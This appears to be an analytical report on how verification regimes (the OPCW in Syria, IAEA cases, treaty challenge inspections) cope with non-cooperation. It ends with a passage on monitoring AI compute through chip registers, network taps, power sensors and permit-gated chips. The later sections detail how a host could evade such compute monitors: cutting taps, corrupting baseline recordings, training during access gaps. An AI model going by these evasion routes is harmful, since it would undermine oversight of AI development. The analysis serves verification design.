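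Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 and thought that at least four of them should perhaps have been declared. That proportion may change, because the results of that month's visits were not yet in and the teams chose priority sites first, but it suggests that some suspicions were unfounded and that multiplying the number of suspected sites by an average stockpile would be a mistake.

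Inspectors made the most important discovery that month in the northern coastal and central parts of the country, where they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* cites a Syrian official's count of more than 70 munitions and also reports ingredients for sarin. Samples from decaying barrels buried elsewhere had already tested positive for chemical warfare agents.

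These finds show that Syria's declaration was incomplete, which had long been disputed. In June the new government amended it to add, among other things, another production facility. The finds do not yet show how much agent Assad's government kept. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014, but all 42 were empty. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that early in November a team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

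The attributions have been tested less thoroughly since Syria granted access. In January 2026 the team published its fifth report, OPCW (2026), on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. It was the first investigation in which Syria cooperated, with officials providing documents and information. The team concluded that an air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder that injured 35 named people, and found nothing concrete to support the former government's denials.

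Even then, the team did not visit Kafr Zeita, because of security and logistical problems and because its experts thought little evidence would remain there so long after the attack. Most of the evidence had come from outside, as at Ltamenah. The OPCW had received the cylinder in April 2017, six months after the attack. To test whether someone had planted it, specialists simulated more than 40,000 trajectories, and chemists looked for signs of chlorine in the corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and its brass valve.

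Syria's new cooperation makes the Kafr Zeita finding more secure, but the case does not independently confirm the earlier findings. The same team used the same methods, and Syria's new rulers fought Assad and have strong reasons to accept findings against him. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* says that some of the bombs found in May match those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's report that month mentions the bombs but does not make that connection. If laboratories confirm the match, it will show that Assad's government kept the kind of weapon investigators had described, but not who dropped the bombs on Ltamenah.

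Air force records would be a better test, because orders and flight logs for March 2017 could confirm the first report, contradict it or reveal the commanders whom investigators could not identify. Syria says it has given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages from the old programme, but many of those documents have not yet been analysed. So far, discoveries at newly opened sites have led to corrections to Syria's declaration but not to the OPCW's attributions.

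Syria told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but they were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. According to a Security Council briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the cylinders had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard and been destroyed there. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Evidence can be lost even when officials are willing to cooperate, particularly in conditions like Syria's. Its delegate told the council that mines and outside attacks on suspected sites had added to the difficulties (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

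Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria now wants a timetable for ending the special measures against it. Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who succeeded Arias in July 2026, also wants to return the Syrian file to normal, according to the Syrian state agency SANA. Access has improved, but money has become a problem. In May, with most of the suspected sites still to visit, the OPCW estimated that it needed another €12.5 million for Syria in 2027. In October Dallafior warned that late dues might force the organisation to cut its work there. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* singles out the United States among the members that had not paid on time.

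## Which safeguards against non-cooperation have worked

Bashar al-Assad's government kept the OPCW's attribution team out of Syria but could not stop it from reporting. Russia closed the OSCE's mission in Ukraine by declining to renew its mandate. The outcomes differed partly because the two organisations decide under different rules and needed different evidence. The OPCW could use soil samples taken out of Syria, while the OSCE's ceasefire monitors had to be near the front.

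The table below compares ten bodies. The fourth column names anyone who could make a formal decision without the consent of the party withholding cooperation.

| Body | Who supplied the staff | What a party withheld | Who could decide without that party | Monitoring that survived | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean armistice commissions | Both sides, plus four neutral states | Access on both sides; northern officers from the 1990s | Nobody | Swedish and Swiss observers in the South | Inspections never resumed after 1956; northern seats remain empty |
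| ABM Treaty commission | The two governments | A truthful account of the Krasnoyarsk radar | Nobody | American satellites | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 |
| New START commission | The two governments | Russian meetings, inspections and data | Nobody | Satellites; launch notices under older agreements | Treaty expired in 2026 before cooperation resumed |
| Donbas joint centre | Ukraine and Russia | Russian officers | Nobody | OSCE patrols, until 2022 | Russian officers never returned |
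| OSCE mission in Ukraine | The OSCE | Russian consent to renewal | Nobody | None by the mission | Mission closed in 2022 |
| Istanbul grain centre | Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN | Russian inspectors for four days; later, Russian consent to ships | Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN, briefly | Turkish and UN inspections in 2022 | Scheme ended in July 2023 |
| UN inspectorates in Iraq | Mostly governments until 1999, then the UN | Documents and sites; all access for nearly four years | Security Council, subject to veto | Foreign intelligence, from 1998 to 2002 | Inspectors returned in 2002; invasion followed in 2003 |
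| IAEA in North Korea | The IAEA | Waste sites and fuel measurements, then all access | IAEA Board; Security Council, subject to veto | Satellites | North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 |
| IAEA in Iran | The IAEA | Camera recordings, some inspectors, then the bombed plants | IAEA Board; until October 2025, any member of the nuclear deal could trigger sanctions | Satellites; occasional visits to Bushehr | Enriched uranium still unaccounted for |
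| OPCW in Syria | The OPCW | Visas, sites and a full declaration | OPCW members, by two-thirds vote | Samples, witnesses and flight records | Team blamed the air force; access improved after Assad fell |

In the five cases where nobody could decide without the refusing party, that party gave way only once, when a new Soviet leadership gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar. In the other five, where the verification body could decide alone, the record is mixed. Iraq, North Korea and Syria all readmitted inspectors at some point, but Iran still keeps them out of its bombed plants. Most of these returns followed a threat of force, a bargain or a change of government. The power to decide alone has helped these bodies reach a judgement more than it has helped them gain access.

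### A sample of failures

These cases are a biased sample, because all of them involve a breakdown in cooperation. Most inspections take place as agreed. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before their dispute. According to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that the destruction of the last declared stockpile was completed in 2023.

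Many lapses in cooperation are also too routine to become formal cases. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. The United States was late with both its implementing law and its declaration on the chemical industry. The OPCW avoided calling this non-compliance and offered legal and technical help. The help worked slowly, and 97 countries still lacked some of the necessary national measures in 2013. Penalties would probably have achieved less, because many of these governments lacked staff and expertise and were not being defiant.

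The ten cases are good evidence of how safeguards perform once a government has decided to refuse, but not of how many refusals they prevent, because a deterred refusal leaves no dispute to study. They are also not ten independent tests, since Russia or the Soviet Union was a refusing party in five of them.

### Decisions that one party cannot block

According to a legal commentary cited by Trapp, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention let its Executive Council decide by a two-thirds vote because a consensus rule would have let any objector block a quick response to a suspected violation. In 2018, voting also allowed the convention's full Conference to replace the joint investigation in Syria that Russia had vetoed in the UN Security Council.

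A vote is most useful when the organisation can carry out the decision itself. OPCW staff could analyse samples and interview witnesses without Syria's help, so the 2018 vote led to findings. But the IAEA's Board could not get inspectors into North Korea's waste stores by voting, and the remaining parties in Istanbul could not make the grain corridor safe from the Russian navy.

Voting exposes each member to the risk that a coalition will outvote it over an accusation it believes to be false. High voting thresholds reduce that risk, but they also make it easier for a guilty party to find enough allies to block a decision. Voting can also damage the organisation. Trapp describes how disputes over chemical weapons in Syria and Britain polarised the OPCW's decision-making bodies, which had previously handled most compliance problems cooperatively.

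A treaty between two governments can include this safeguard only if an outsider has the casting vote. Washington and Moscow never gave an outsider that power over their nuclear forces.

### Staff and money from outside

Outsiders can take over the work of a party's inspectors, as Turkish and UN teams could for Russia's grain inspectors, but they don't gain the party's authority over its own forces. Nobody could replace the Russian officers in the Donbas, for example, because separatist commanders listened to them.

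Independent staff also make findings easier to defend. OPCW inspectors may not take instructions from any government, and legal immunities protect them from the host state. UNSCOM, which used inspectors lent by governments and Americans who eavesdropped on Iraq, had become hard to defend by 1999.

A host can weaken even an independent team by rejecting its best people, as Iran did in 2023. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, limits this tactic. *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on the treaty's inspection protocol, explains that a state may strike individuals off the list of inspectors in advance. If it objects to someone it has already accepted, the objection takes effect after 30 days, and once the state has notice of an inspection it cannot remove anyone from the team. If it rejects so many people that inspections would suffer, the head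 of the organisation must refer the matter to the Executive Council. These rules would prevent last-minute removals, though a government could still reject a few experienced inspectors when no inspection is pending.

Keeping an inspectorate independent requires money and can reduce its expertise. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years of service, which makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In November 2024 members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. Unpaid dues are another weakness. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, avoided this problem because Iraqi oil revenue funded it, but few other inspectorates could expect such an income.

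### Monitoring that continues without entry

How well remote monitoring can replace on-site inspection depends on what inspectors need to verify. Satellites could find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

The test-ban treaty relies on remote monitoring more than any of the other agreements in the table. Its international network detects shock waves in the ground and sea, low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites an American estimate that a government wanting 90 per cent confidence of evading the seismic stations would have to keep an underground explosion below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. Much smaller tests might still help it check an old weapon design, so the network reduces the scope for cheating but does not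 eliminate it.

Host countries own and run the stations, so one of them could disconnect its own, but it could not switch off those across the border, which would still record a large enough explosion. Every member also has a right to the data, including governments that own no satellites. This shared access matters for the credibility of an accusation, since some states opposed the use of national technical means during the negotiations, arguing that the few countries with the best sensors would use them selectively.

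Remote monitoring is less intrusive than inspection, but it is expensive to build and works only for activities that give off a signal. A government can also abuse it by releasing only the images that support its case.

### Consequences that follow refusal

A deadline is useful because it establishes when delay has become refusal, but there needs to be a penalty for missing it. New START set a deadline for holding a commission session but no penalty, and Russia let the deadline pass. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW when it missed a deadline there. The loss meant little to Assad, but it meant the OPCW could offer to restore the vote under his successors.

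Reciprocal suspension has the worst record of these measures. In Korea in 1956 it ended neutral inspection on both sides, and in 2023 it did not bring Russia back to New START. It may be worth threatening, and it spares the injured party from fulfilling its obligations without getting anything in return. But it is a poor way to restore inspections because it reduces them further.

When a case is referred to the UN Security Council, any permanent member can veto action. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. But in Iran, as in Iraq in 1998, threatening a penalty did more to secure access for inspectors than imposing it.

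Threats seem to work best when the refusing party believes, correctly, that it can still avoid the penalty by cooperating. Iraq had reason to doubt this once Washington rejected the idea that disarmament alone should end sanctions. Promises can work in the same way, as the prospect of another arms treaty did in the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

Penalties for non-cooperation do the most harm and carry the greatest risk of abuse. Broad sanctions hurt people who had no say in the refusal, and the states that impose them lose trade. An automatic penalty prevents a guilty party's allies from stalling, but it also gives more power to whoever can trigger it. The United States, for example, tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran even after leaving the nuclear deal.

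### Two inspection rules without a real test

Treaty drafters have tried to combine several of these safeguards in a single procedure. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so 31 have to object. If neither country in the dispute has a seat, the inspection goes ahead as long as 11 members support it, abstain or are absent.

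Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council, so 22 can block it by abstaining. *Article IV*, an American commentary on the treaty's verification rules, recounts a long argument over this requirement. Some states wanted a "red light" system, in which inspections would proceed unless the Council stopped them. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the Council would have to approve each inspection, and some of those wanted approval to require two-thirds of the votes. The states compromised on 30 votes.

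The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* and the two commentaries on the test ban give these timetables:

| Step | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides | Within 12 hours of the request | Within 96 hours of the request |
| Formal notice to the host | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | At least 24 hours before the team arrives |
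| Team enters the country | As soon as possible | Within 6 days of the request |
| Team reaches the area | Within 36 hours of arrival | Within 36 hours of arrival |
| Inspection inside begins | Within 108 hours of arrival | Within 72 hours of arrival |
| Longest inspection | 84 hours | 60 days, with a possible 70 more |

The 108 hours in the chemical timetable consist of 36 to bring the team to the site and up to 72 to negotiate its boundary. With 12 hours' notice added, a host could have five days to clear a building. To limit what can be removed, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits themselves and can check departing vehicles, within limits that protect the host's secrets. They can also take air and soil samples in a 50-metre-wide strip around the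 boundary. But people and private cars may leave unsearched, so a host could easily remove a flask, although removing a production line would be hard.

Test-ban inspectors might not start work until nine days after an inspection is requested, and the host would learn of the request within six hours. The delay is less damaging than it sounds because the host cannot remove the cavity left by an underground explosion, though some other traces fade quickly. The team may have up to 40 members, or more if it drills, and may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. An inspection needs approval to start, but after the team reports, within 25 days, the work continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote.

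The challenge-inspection rule protects better against a suspect with powerful friends, while the test-ban rule protects better against harassment. IAEA votes give a rough idea of how demanding the test-ban rule would be. It requires 30 of 51 votes, or 59 per cent, which is equivalent to 21 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board. The finding against Iran in June 2025 won 19 votes and would have failed under that rule, while the referral of September 2026 won 23 and would have passed. Chalmers and Wingo cite a warning by the US National Academy of Sciences that the Council might demand so much evidence that no inspection ever takes place.

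The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a remedy against inspection requests meant to harass them. After an inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the state that requested it abused its rights and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost. This review comes too late to protect any secrets the inspectors have seen, so the convention relies on managed access, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see.

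### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Although the chemical convention's rule is permissive, no member had requested an inspection under it by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW.

Governments have had easier options than a challenge inspection. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain without one. Britain said in 2003 that it preferred to raise its doubts informally and in confidence. Some countries replied with corrected declarations or an invitation to visit, but other doubts remained because records of past activities no longer existed. The possibility of a challenge may have encouraged those replies, although nobody can show that it did.

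A formal accusation also carries risks. The accuser has to name the site and supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors then find nothing, the suspect will claim to have been cleared, even if it used the five days to clean up the site. The accused can also use a public procedure against its accusers. Chalmers and Wingo describe how Russia responded when 45 countries used the convention's milder clarification procedure to ask it about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia questioned whether he had been poisoned with the nerve agent Novichok, circulated confidential correspondence and sent formal requests of its own.

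An inspection visit also would not have answered the most pressing question in some of the gravest cases. After someone used Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in England in 2018, Britain wanted Russia to explain how the nerve agent had got there. Inspecting a Russian laboratory might have revealed an undeclared programme, but it probably would not have shown who carried out the attack.

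Syria was a more promising target for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after the attack at Douma. On paper, they had time, since inspectors can be inside a site five days after the host receives notice. If Syria had refused, every other member would have seen it breach a clear duty. But the inspectors would still have depended on Syria for safe passage through a war, and the procedure gives them no way to force entry.

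Missing paperwork could also delay the first challenge inspection. At the end of May 2025, 20 of the convention's 193 members had given the OPCW no usable information about visas for its inspectors. Fifty-one had not named the airports or border crossings where a team could enter, and 107 had no radio frequencies on file for the team to use. Members could fix all of this without renegotiating anything, and if a government kept putting it off, that would be an early sign of how it might treat a challenge inspection.

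### What a refusal proves

If a government refused a challenge inspection, others would take it as a sign of guilt. Refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent governments rarely refuse.

Suppose 1,000 governments receive a request for inspection and 100 of them are cheating. If cheaters refuse 90 per cent of the time and honest governments refuse 30 per cent of the time, 90 cheaters and 270 honest governments will refuse. Cheaters then account for 90 of the 360 refusals. A government that refuses therefore has a 25 per cent chance of being a cheater, up from 10 per cent before it refused, but is still probably honest.

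Now suppose honest governments refuse only 5 per cent of the time. Just 45 of them turn the inspectors away, cheaters account for 90 of 135 refusals, and the chance of cheating rises to about 67 per cent. With *h* as the share of honest governments that refuse, the general sum is:

*chance of cheating after a refusal = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × h)*

Cheaters behave the same way in both examples, so the clue is weak in the first and strong in the second only because honest governments behave differently.

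Nobody can measure *h* for a real government, but analysts can identify what raises it. Saddam Hussein feared for his own safety, which gave him a reason to refuse access whether or not he had weapons. Western analysts who treated each Iraqi refusal as evidence of a stockpile were in effect assuming a low *h*. Iran expects further air strikes, so its refusal to say where its surviving uranium is reveals less than the same refusal would have in 2016. But a reason raises *h* only for the refusals it could explain, and fear of bombing doesn't explain why Iran withheld camera recordings in 2021.

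Managed access can lower *h* because it gives an honest government less reason to refuse an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can restrict laboratory tests to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, which keeps a company's other formulas secret. In exceptional cases, it can admit a single inspector to a sensitive room. If a government has these options and still refuses, the refusal is stronger evidence of a violation.

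The gain shrinks if the restrictions also make it safe for cheaters to admit inspectors. If half the cheaters in the second example accepted the inspectors and hid the evidence under a cover, only about 53 per cent of refusals would come from cheaters, and more cheaters would pass inspection. The convention therefore obliges a host that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and it goes to every member.

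## Whether such a body could monitor AI compute

No treaty yet limits AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models. Researchers have drafted such limits, borrowing heavily from nuclear and chemical inspection. A body that checked them could face the same absent staff, refused visits, disconnected sensors and missing records. It would also have less time to respond, because a large data centre can finish a forbidden computation within days, and inspectors who arrive afterwards will find all its chips still in place.

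### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could cap the number of chips a country holds or the size of its training runs, or restrict how it uses its data centres. A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model, and researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference.

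One detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects artificial superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10²². The ban would cover a run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

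Governments that wanted a looser agreement would still need many of the same checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper written mostly at the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues say that inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and obeys the rules. Inspectors also have to establish that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

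Finding hidden chips may be the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this search will fail before the other checks do, because the number of chips needed for a violation is likely to shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could achieve in four years what takes 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, although such research is harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

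### How much computation fits into an access gap

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100. Training never keeps every chip fully busy, so assume 40 per cent utilisation. The site then performs:

*100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day*

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about three days, and a run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ takes seven hours. The table shows how much this site and a site a tenth of its size could compute during various gaps in access or reporting.

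| Gap | Length | FLOP with 100,000 chips | FLOP with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection proposed by Scher and colleagues | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Test-ban inspection | 9 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Access dispute under the Iran nuclear deal | 24 days | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Interval between the draft's chip-register updates | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

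These figures assume that the host had its code and data ready and devoted the whole site to one purpose, but they are not the worst case. With less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic but realistic, the same chips would work about two and a half times as fast. Hosts have also held out for much longer than any official timetable; Iraq did so for nearly four years.

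Delay does more harm to inspections of AI compute than to inspections under the test-ban treaty, because computation leaves nothing at the site as hard to remove as the cavity from an underground explosion. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the host can copy to another site. Copying the file leaves no discrepancy in the inventory, unlike removing a cylinder of uranium. Short-notice visits therefore cannot prevent a forbidden training run at a large site. Inspectors would have to watch continuously or hold records that the operator could not rewrite later.

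### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters and would require 14 days' notice before any chips moved. Suppliers' records would help less with chips from China's emerging domestic industry.

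The chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could find more. They would need to find far more, because even 1 per cent of the world's stock is about 200,000 chips, twice as many as in the example above.

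Records could also show who rents chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing use twice a year to the American export-control agency or accredited auditors, with billing and usage records as evidence. Companies already keep these records, so this check could start sooner than most. But a customer could split its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. And with reports only every six months, a run could finish months before it was reported.

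Satellites can detect large data centres without the host's cooperation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is distinctive. Satellites may miss smaller sites. Scher and colleagues are similarly confident that sites with 10,000 chips can be detected, unsure about those with 1,000 and doubtful about those with fewer than 100.

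After a government stops cooperating, outsiders can still partly observe buildings and power use, but not what the chips compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. If a large site stays hot, outsiders can estimate the most it could have computed, and if it goes cold, they have good evidence that it isn't training anything.

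### Checking what the chips compute

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors at the site could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras, and that physical access can often make up for immature technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and argues that resident inspectors who could question staff would make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible for a project with many employees, but an inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

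Inspectors could check for a forbidden run by keeping accounts of chip time, much as the IAEA does for uranium. The operator declares what each chip did, the inspectors verify as much of this as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden run. In 30 days the 100,000-chip site performs about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up 1 per cent of the month's work. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's activity. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to account for about 90 per cent.

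Inspectors can verify a declaration by re-running a random sample of the declared work with the same code and data, then comparing the results. If 1 per cent of the declared entries were false, 300 random samples would catch at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Re-running work requires access to code, data and weights that companies and governments guard closely, so both sides would need a computing centre that each trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Sampling also tests only declared work, and a cheating operator would leave the forbidden run out of the declaration.

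Network taps could help close that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching devices to every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The devices record the time and a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later choose a fingerprint, ask for the data behind it, check that the two match and have a secure facility repeat the computation. The operator cannot substitute an innocent record after learning which one the inspectors want.

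Cankaya and colleagues offer only a schematic design. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that engineers could fit taps to existing data centres, either at the outside connection or deeper in the network. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with random sampling, repeated computation on several different machines and physical monitoring.

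Small pilots have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which uses taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also reports that another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that the team publishes its failures as well as its successes. The technology needs independent attackers at this stage, but this is the developers' account of their own field, and a rack holds far fewer than 100,000 chips.

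Power sensors give a weaker signal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an inspector could fail to rule out from a power record. In the worst case, measured on Nvidia A100 chips, this was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, which makes the record almost useless by itself. Under the tightest restrictions, and when the inspector could also re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. Even that share of a month's work at the example site is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft treaty's limit.

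A later experiment was more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which forbidden training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held for separate monitors on 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour and would need some way of combining the readings.

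Kimpson's monitor compares the electrical current with an earlier recording of honest work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss the same activity later. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, and a host that kept them away that day could weaken the monitor for as long as it used that recording. Software that classifies work from power and network readings has a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators trying to fool it.

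Engineers could make forbidden training impractical instead of relying on inspectors to observe it. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, though inspectors would have to check that nobody rewired the connections. Better methods of training across slow connections would make this approach less effective.

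Security features inside the chips could reveal the most because they could log the work the chips do, but they are also further from use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to build features that could resist a capable government trying to cheat secretly. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since then.

Baker and colleagues group the options into six largely independent layers. The three technical layers are chip features, network taps, and power and other physical sensors. The three that depend on people are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so inspectors could still have a working check if another layer failed. This redundancy is mostly theoretical for now. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around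 the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers are nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team.

### Four kinds of refusal

The table shows what each method would lose if one government stopped cooperating.

| Method | Empty seat | Refused visit | Cut sensor | Withheld records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Suppliers still report, but nobody can jointly approve transfers | Nobody can match the register to the chips | Little effect | Register goes out of date; foreign suppliers' sales records remain |
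| Satellites and power monitoring | Little effect | Large sites stay visible | Satellites continue; meters at the site go dark | Harder to interpret what the images show |
| On-site inspection | Routine visits continue if they need no joint approval | Stops | Inspectors can still watch in person | Inspectors can count chips but not check past use |
| Network and power sensors | Data still arrive, but nobody can jointly settle a discrepancy | Nobody can check for tampering | Leaves a permanent gap | Fingerprints remain with no data to compare |
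| Re-running declared work | Stops if both sides must approve samples | Can continue if the host sends data | Inspectors cannot tell whether the list of work is complete | Stops |
| Bandwidth limits in the data centre | Existing limits remain | Nobody can check the cabling | Hidden recabling becomes easier | Little effect |

Cutting a network tap leaves a lasting gap in inspectors' records, much as unplugging IAEA cameras did at Iran's centrifuge workshops. If the tap is off for a week, inspectors have no fingerprints to check the operator's later account of that week. A power meter that kept running would at least show whether the chips had been busy. Different kinds of sensors are therefore more useful than several copies of one sensor, provided that the host cannot disable them all with the same switch.

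Withholding records does less damage if network taps have already logged the data transfers. Inspectors could then show that the operator had sent or received particular data at a particular time and now refused to produce it, though they still wouldn't know what the data contained. That complaint would be more precise than the one the United States could make when Russia stopped sending New START notifications.

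Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume the refusing party was hiding something worse. The first suggestion is sound, because inspectors would not have to prove an illegal run that they were prevented from seeing. The presumption is riskier, because honest governments also have strong reasons to keep foreigners away from data centres that do military or intelligence work. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which would give these governments less reason to refuse once the automated checks are reliable.

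### Chips that need a permit

In most of the earlier cases, refusal stopped the monitoring, but the suspect activity could continue. Some researchers want to reverse this by building chips that stop or slow down unless someone renews their permission to run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include a form of renewable licence built into the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it.

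A licence could be a digitally signed permit, issued by the verification body, that lets a particular chip run for a fixed time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts down. If the host has admitted inspectors and supplied its records, the body signs another permit before the first runs out. Otherwise the chip stops without the body having to act. This makes a licence harder to defeat than a kill switch, which relies on a command that a host might block by unplugging a cable.

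The length of the permit determines how much a host can compute after it refuses:

*permit length = permitted FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation)*

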